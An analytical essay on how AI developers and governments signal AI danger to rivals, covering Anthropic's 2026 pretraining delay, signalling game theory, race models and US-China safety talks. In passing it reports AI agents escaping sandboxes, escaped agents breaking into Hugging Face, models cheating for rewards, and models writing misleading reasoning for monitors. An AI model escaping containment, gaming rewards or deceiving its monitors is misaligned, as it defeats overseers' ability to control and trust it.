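- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the alignment of its models (how reliably they do what their developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces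 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

Amodei had made the broader argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that developers should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

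Amodei also hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions, which he calls a "Race to the Top". One way he encourages this is by asking people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise the practice whether or not it influenced their decision, so the other companies may be misled about how much it matters to recruits.

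The delay itself probably postpones dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought that figure slightly too low. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic has not stopped its research, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

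The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it, though it sounds like less of a sacrifice. Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His voluntary measures would gain far less time than that. So would the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days he proposes, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

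### How OpenAI responded

Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted every developer to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

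This answer was friendly but did not commit OpenAI to a delay of its own. OpenAI could reply that it had already paused. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September the company had stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training and tests.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such a pause involves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. Yet according to OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof, it had an unusually strong new model in training from 28 August. The pause may have covered only some of its work or lasted less than two weeks. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have wanted to know which was true.

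Amodei's announcement also followed months of similar statements. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development everywhere at once. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. By the end of November, another executive's statement that AI was moving too fast conveyed little. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared Altman's essay to a headline from a satirical newspaper, because Altman could do something about the pace himself.

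### Why a competitor may discount a warning

Competitors can be right to discount a warning even when the sender is not lying. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard model of cheap talk.

Suppose a developer discovers how dangerous a new training method is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Its competitor knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the competitor then chooses how cautious to be, on the same scale. The competitor would like its caution to match the danger exactly. The developer wants the competitor to be more cautious than that by an amount b, perhaps because a slow competitor is good for business. Each side's loss is the square of how far the outcome is from what it wanted:

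competitor's loss = (caution − danger)²

developer's loss = (caution − danger − b)²

Let b be 0.05. If the competitor believed exact figures, a developer that had found a danger of 0.50 would report 0.55. The competitor would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the developer would exaggerate further, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Rough categories can survive, as long as the developer never gains by naming the wrong one. The largest possible number of categories is the largest N for which

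2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the developer can credibly send at most three different messages. Each category also has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2, because a developer near a boundary is always tempted to choose the more alarming word. This fixes the boundaries:

| Message | Actual danger | Competitor's caution |
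|---|---|---|
| "Slight" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Serious" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A developer that finds a danger of exactly 0.467 wants caution of 0.517. That is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733, so the developer has no reason to prefer either message.

The word "serious" has to cover more than half the scale. A developer that has found a danger of 0.95 has to send the same message as one that has found 0.50, and the competitor responds to both with 0.733. So competitors take too little care in the worst cases. If b is 0.25 or more, only one category is left, and the competitor chooses 0.5 whatever the developer tells it.

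This can happen even if the developer isn't greedy. It might want extra caution because it would suffer from a competitor's accident without sharing the competitor's profits, and the competitor would still discount its warnings. Frontier developers are probably somewhat better off than the model implies, because they deal with one another repeatedly and one caught exaggerating will find it harder to persuade the others next time. But if a developer's worst predictions concern AI models that nobody has built yet, it may be years before anyone can tell whether it exaggerated.

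### What employees told Axios

Employees may have less reason than executives to exaggerate. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

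The employees described two technical problems. Models trained by trial and error learn to cheat to win rewards, and get better at cheating as they become more capable. The most advanced models also write down less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the unreleased models were much stronger. Six days later Anthropic announced its delay. It had meant to begin pretraining in November, so it had presumably been planning the delay for some time, and the article is unlikely to have caused it.

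Employees who own shares in an AI company lose money if the boom slows, so their alarm is easier to believe than an executive's call for rules that would also bind competitors. But the two dozen sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from their accounts what most of their colleagues think.

The article also gave competitors existence information, since it reported that two companies had models well beyond anything on sale and that trial-and-error training was producing rapid gains. The companies had already made much of this obvious. Anthropic, for example, had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Georgy Flerov had to infer a secret project from the absence of fission papers, but AI developers publish what their secret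 models can do.

### When a pause is convincing

A pause can convince a competitor that a developer is worried when words fail to, but only if an unworried developer would lose too much by pausing. Suppose any developer gains 3 from being believed, through better regulation, recruits or goodwill. A worried developer loses 2 by pausing and an unworried one loses 5, so only the worried developer gains overall. It loses less because it expects the pause to prevent an accident or a theft, which makes up for some of the lost business.

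- The worried developer gains 3 − 2 = 1 by pausing, so it pauses.
- The unworried developer would lose 5 − 3 = 2, so it carries on.

Anyone who sees a pause can then conclude that the developer is worried. Now suppose the unworried developer's loss from pausing falls to 2.5, perhaps because it is short of computers and could not have trained much anyway. It would be 0.5 better off overall if it paused, so both kinds of developer pause and observers learn nothing, even though the worried developer still loses 2. Once observers realise this, they will also reward pauses less. How much a pause reveals therefore depends on how much more an unworried developer would have lost by pausing.

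Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguished four ways of making a signal costly:

- tying one's hands, with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start and cannot get back;
- instalment costs, which the sender commits to keep paying;
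- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover later.

"Decoding Intentions" used Anthropic as its main example from industry. Anthropic had held back its first chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which the paper interpreted as a willingness to avoid a frantic race. The paper judged OpenAI's careful account of GPT-4's risks a less effective signal, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman complained to her about the criticism. But holding back Claude was a weak message to competitors, because Anthropic explained it publicly only in 2023, too late to influence OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT.

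Anthropic avoided that mistake in November 2026 by announcing its delay while it was still going on. By the report's classification, the six weeks are a sunk cost and the 14-day wait is an instalment cost. Neither ties Anthropic's hands very firmly, since Amodei called the wait an experiment and can decide for himself in January whether the company has made enough progress. Better security is a reducible cost, because it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and even a company with no fear of AI would want to protect its weights from theft.

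Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that even an unworried company might have lost very little by the same delay. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. That risk would deter an outright lie, but not the presentation of a convenient gap in the schedule as a sacrifice, which employees might not think worth exposing. A third, RogerDearnaley, noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling further behind OpenAI.

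Investors did not punish Anthropic either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. They rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading can have many causes. But if investors generally reward a company for looking responsible, an unworried company can also pause without hurting its share price. Parekh also cites Reuters's observation that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter wait is consistent with a worried company that fears falling behind if it acts alone, but also with a company that would like its competitors to share the burden.

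The transfer of more than 100 technical employees is better evidence that Anthropic is worried. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese article that called the delay clearly costly, adds that the group includes several senior team leaders and that dozens of people had moved in the preceding months. Such people are scarce, and an unworried company would feel their absence from capabilities work for as long as it lasted. Competitors can also find out whether the transfer happened, because researchers in the field know one another and change employers often. Together, the measures make it more likely that Anthropic is worried, but Anthropic isn't giving up enough to prove that it is.

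OpenAI's autumn pause raises similar doubts. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed a joint safety pause with staff while the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing its largest training runs, since it can use those computers to serve customers. But OpenAI acted after an actual escape, which gave it a good reason to pause, whatever its motives.

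### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers had withheld models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text in passable English, but released only a small version. It was concerned that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should publish. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

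Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. It had no language product to sell at the time, so withholding the model cost it little revenue and brought it a great deal of attention. A laboratory that saw no danger might have done the same. OpenAI did lose some goodwill among researchers who expected it to share its work, but outsiders could not easily judge how that loss compared with the benefit of the publicity.

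Withholding the model also did not protect the method, because OpenAI had published a paper describing the design and how it had gathered the training text. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of similar size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had written in February that others would be able to reproduce its results. The staged release gave people nine months to study the smaller versions, but it also persuaded many of them that talk of dangerous models was marketing.

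Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools.

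This was a stronger signal than the one OpenAI sent with GPT-2, because Anthropic's business was selling AI models and it gave up sales of its best one. The partners also included direct competitors, who could check the danger for themselves by testing whether the model found real flaws in their own code. Still, the restriction also benefited Anthropic, since a model that big companies want and cannot freely buy is good advertising.

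OpenAI answered within a week by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work. It copied both the product and the restriction, which is roughly what Amodei means by a race to the top. Every developer also learned from the announcement that a general-purpose model could find such flaws in large numbers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards. Mowshowitz objects that a company can also set the example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks this works less well.

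### What OpenAI's o1 revealed

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest example of how much a competitor can learn from a model whose workings are hidden, although its release was not a warning. OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Users could read a summary of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's actual reasoning, and also cited competitive advantage, since competitors could have trained their own models on the full text.

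OpenAI published two charts showing that o1 solved more problems the longer OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and the longer it spent on each problem. The charts gave competitors a valuable hint about where to spend their money.

About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for download, with a paper explaining how it worked. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for the finished version of o1. The simple core of the method was to give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right. An experimental version trained with no human examples of reasoning improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the same competition.

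In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematics that described the reinforcement learning algorithm it would use for R1. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by those models. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Most likely, o1 confirmed a line of research DeepSeek was already pursuing and showed that it was worth much more investment.

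Hiding o1's reasoning was therefore of limited use. It made the model harder to copy directly, but DeepSeek mainly needed to know that long reasoning worked and that reinforcement learning could produce it. OpenAI had announced both. A developer that warns of a dangerous capability and names the kind of training that produced it should expect capable competitors to reproduce it similarly quickly.

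Evidence offered to show that a danger is real can have the same effect. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then all moved their forecasts of fully automated AI research forward to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Rival developers could read METR's estimate and conclude that they should automate their own research sooner.

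### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that the danger can increase as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

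A worked example with two teams shows how. Skill can be anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely, and safety anything from 0 to 1. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Each team hates the other so much that it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The outcome depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows how skilled anyone is, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning only from 50 to about 55 per cent, while adding a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it won.
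- If each team knows only its own skill, it does best to set its safety at half its skill. The winner's skill averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is about 33 per cent.
- If both teams know both skills, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it. The average risk is about 42 per cent.

The average covers races with very different risks. A leader ahead by 0.1 chooses safety of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by more than 1, which happens a quarter of the time, can be completely safe. So learning the size of the lead makes a close race more dangerous, but it can reassure a team that is far ahead.

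Later writers have questioned how general the result is. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), found that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the kind of race. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), made a more basic objection, questioning the common assumption that developers are in an arms race. If the winner's AI is likely enough to kill everyone, a selfish developer should not want to race even if its competitor does.

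Grace's point explains why a warning can help despite the information it leaks. In the race model, every team already knows how its safety level affects the chance of disaster, so a warning would add nothing. Real developers disagree about this, and a competitor that learns the danger is worse than it thought has a reason to slow down. But the same announcement usually reveals how far the sender has got. A developer would do best to convey the danger without revealing its position, especially in a close race. The Axios article did the reverse. It made clear that both companies had much stronger models, but its evidence of danger was limited to anonymous descriptions.

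Amodei describes a close race, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart. In the model's terms, Anthropic's delay is a developer giving up some of its lead for safety, and it can't give up more than it has without being overtaken. If OpenAI and Google also delayed their next models by six weeks, Anthropic would regain its lead and could delay again. A matching delay by a competitor would therefore help Anthropic far more than an essay agreeing with it, and would be better evidence that the competitor had believed the warning.

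## Warnings between Chinese and American AI communities

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning of AI models escaping human constraints. Like Bohr and Heisenberg, Chinese and American AI researchers share a field but work under rival governments. They are much better off in most other respects, because their countries are not at war, they publish a great deal and many of them still meet openly. A researcher who is puzzled by a colleague's remark can usually ask what it meant. Deciding whether to believe a warning is harder, because each country would gain if the other slowed down.

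### What the Qiushi essay claims

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") was published in 2026 under the name 青原 (Qing Yuan). Most of the essay deals with familiar subjects, such as deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. But one paragraph ends with a warning that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

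In English, an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, may have a looser meaning. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The difference matters little here, because the words about goals and survival are clear in both readings.

Qing Yuan did not name a model, a laboratory or an incident. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes public examples from both countries. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government testing sandbox. Readers cannot tell whether Qing Yuan had these in mind or something that a Chinese laboratory has not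 published. The warning therefore leaked nothing useful, but American developers could learn nothing new about AI from it, only what a Party journal was willing to print.

In the essay, Qing Yuan wanted countries to share tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws, draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but did not call for slower development. Qing Yuan also blamed "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for eroding trust and making joint risk assessment harder through repeated export controls.

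### Who it was meant for

The Party publishes *Qiushi* mainly for its officials, though foreign analysts read it closely. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also mentions a more cautious reading, that the passage gave the journal's own view and Chinese policy had not changed.

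The warning went only slightly beyond what officials had already written, which is a good reason to think the concern is sincere. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a later commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and Qing Yuan built the essay's recommendations around that speech. Officials are unlikely to have spent two years preparing this record to deceive Americans.

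The essay could also be meant for officials in China. The country is working on a broader AI law, and guidelines from May 2026 require developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents. Officials who must enforce such rules need to hear why they matter. The essay could serve this purpose and still express sincere concern.

Qing Yuan more plausibly used the danger to support China's existing diplomatic aims than to influence the United States. Those aims include a larger role for the United Nations and for the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. The essay did appear three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Qing Yuan complains in it about export controls. But *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the date is weak evidence. An author who wanted Americans to slow down would probably also have asked them to,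 or at least welcomed the American executives who had called for a slowdown, and Qing Yuan did neither.

On 27 November the journal's website published an extract from the essay, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors were evidently willing to repeat the warning about human survival, which the extract includes. It omits the complaint about export controls, but this may only be because it covers the first part of the essay.

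The essay is decent evidence that people with influence in China take loss of control seriously, but much weaker evidence that China would slow down. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The essay barely weakens the claim that China won't. A government that fears a technology may still fear a rival's version more, as the Allied physicists did with the bomb.

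### How China received the American warnings

Chinese readers had heard similar warnings from Americans two months earlier. On 8 September Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A Chinese report, translated by Cowhig (2026), appeared on a state media site two days later and included the researchers' caveat that they were not warning of an imminent high-level threat.

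The call to slow down that followed got a hostile reception. Beijing dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), and the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing saw the call as an attempt to hold China back. The description of the danger reached China largely intact, but the proposed remedy made people suspicious of the senders.

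The Chinese suspicion was reasonable, since the American executives calling for restraint ran the leading companies and their government was restricting China's supply of chips. Krasodomski (2026) raised a similar concern in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, advising readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

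China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, responded to a different part of the American message. In an essay of 13 September, he worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could disturb social stability, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. He did not mention extinction. China uses much of the same software as the United States, but the large partners Anthropic had named for early defensive access to Mythos were American, so for a Chinese security official the warning to defenders was also news of an American weapon.

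Official statements are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers think. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technology and policy communities, much like Americans, were sceptical of the calls for a slowdown but did not reject them.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some scientists from the two countries avoid this guesswork by meeting and writing down what they agree on. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023. The conveners were two prominent Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two Chinese ones, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first four meetings produced these statements:

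| Meeting | Main points |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to show their systems are safe, and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control, so developers should give safety assurances and countries should agree on red lines they can verify |

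The red lines are the most specific part. Under them, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

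These statements describe dangers without explaining how to create them. Unlike Bohr and Heisenberg, the two sides also have a text that both approved and can look up later. Signing was easy, however, at least for the academics, who did not have to change how any company trained its models.

Some evidence suggests that the statements influenced the Chinese government. The 2024 safety framework appeared six months after the Beijing meeting and named self-copying and power-seeking among its concerns. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains how this could happen, citing Sheehan's view that a wider "world of ideas" helps shape Chinese policy. One of the scientists it discusses, Huang Tiejun, signed the Beijing statement. But these dangers were already standard topics in English-language research, so the officials who drafted the framework could have found them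 there.

Evidence of an effect on laboratories is harder to find. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the red lines in 2024, yet jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such training would not necessarily cross the red line if people approve each step, but it is a move towards it. American companies are also automating their research.

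Researchers and former officials also meet in other settings. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) counts 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts to a public panel on the dangers of AI. According to Pekingnology's transcript, one panellist worried that AI might process information too quickly for people to notice a risk in time. A public panel reaches many more people than a private dialogue, but its speakers can say only what they are willing to have quoted in Beijing and Washington.

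### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have produced much less detail. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at the latest meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed superintelligence without trying to define it.

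Trump said the next day that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the only concrete example, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

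An outsider can hardly check whether a person approved a strike, so either side could break the promise with little risk of being caught. The promise may still have some value, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war on his behalf. The coded locks on nuclear weapons appealed to both sides for the same reason. But "involved" could describe a general who weighs each target or a junior officer who clicks through hundreds.

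Trump and Xi also want different things from further talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked that the two countries address its security risks together. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the guardrails Americans talked about would apply to both countries.

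### What keeps researchers from speaking plainly

Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published research is exempt, so an engineer may need a licence to tell one Chinese colleague privately about something her company could lawfully post online. This is a problem for anyone who has made a dangerous discovery, because they would usually rather share the details with a few people than with everyone.

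Chinese researchers face similar uncertainty. A revision of the state secrets law that took effect in May 2024 extended protection to "work secrets", unclassified information that could do harm if leaked. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information.

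An American laboratory that privately warns a Chinese company about a flaw in its software is in effect also warning the Chinese government, which might use the flaw before anyone repairs it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. Qing Yuan complained that incompatible disclosure rules had delayed repairs to open-source AI models in 2026, but did not mention this obstacle.

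Americans also worry about who they are talking to. In early December the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services. The New York Times took this as broadly confirming one woman's ties to Chinese intelligence. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, objects that the statement confirmed nothing about her and people often misunderstand the intelligence law. Clarke is right that the statement confirmed nothing about her, because a rule that applies to every Chinese national cannot help anyone tell an agent from an ordinary scientist. The rule can still make an American more careful with all Chinese nationals, much as Heisenberg was with Bohr.

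Accusations of copying, like OpenAI's against DeepSeek, also make warnings harder to share, although Beijing calls such accusations groundless. Long records of a model's reasoning are the most convincing evidence that it deceives its supervisors, but OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly to keep competitors from seeing it.

People on both sides suspect that safety terms serve the interests of whoever chose them. An essay published by CISS argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. It argues that China likewise challenges Western dominance by describing AI safety as a global public good. If every description of a danger seems to favour somebody, neither side will find the other's wording very persuasive.

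### Subjects that rivals can discuss

Qing Yuan proposed starting with subjects that are not very sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, in the hope that small projects would build trust for harder ones. These projects would reveal little sensitive information, but they would barely address the risk of models escaping control. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, proposes starting closer to that problem, with technical safety standards.

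*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each area of research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas look suitable: ways of verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling safety problems.

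Other safety research is harder to separate from capabilities. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. If a test automatically scores how well a model breaks into computers, developers can also use it to train a model to do so better. Two governments could safely agree on which dangerous abilities to test for and when to raise the alarm, while each kept its hardest test questions private.

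China and the United States may not need to agree on the ultimate danger of AI to cooperate. *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues that they can do so without trust or consensus, since a model that helps terrorists threatens both countries wherever it was built. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) also recommends coordination against malicious users, along with joint risk assessment. Thorbecke wants direct channels through which companies and researchers could share safety information. These would be most useful for reporting incidents. A developer could say that an agent had escaped through a particular weakness in a common sandbox without explaining how it had trained the agent.

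Much of what Americans know about the dangers of Chinese models comes from testing them directly, which is possible because Chinese companies have released many of their models for download. Chinese researchers cannot examine Mythos in the same way. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. That would make them harder to copy, but American researchers would have to rely much more on what Chinese developers chose to tell them.

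## Ways to prove a danger to a rival without revealing the method

A developer that wants a rival to believe a warning has better tools than a hint. It can publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of a text it keeps secret for now. It can publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can also let an outside evaluator inspect the evidence, or tell the rival in confidence.

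| Method | What it proves | What it leaks | What the receiver has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The sender had a certain text on a certain date | That there is a secret, and the text itself if someone can guess it | The hash function and the date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely worded claim is true | The claim | The cryptography and the program that checks the claim |
| Outside evaluator | Experts who saw the evidence accept the conclusion | The conclusion, and anything the evaluator lets slip | The evaluator's skill and independence |
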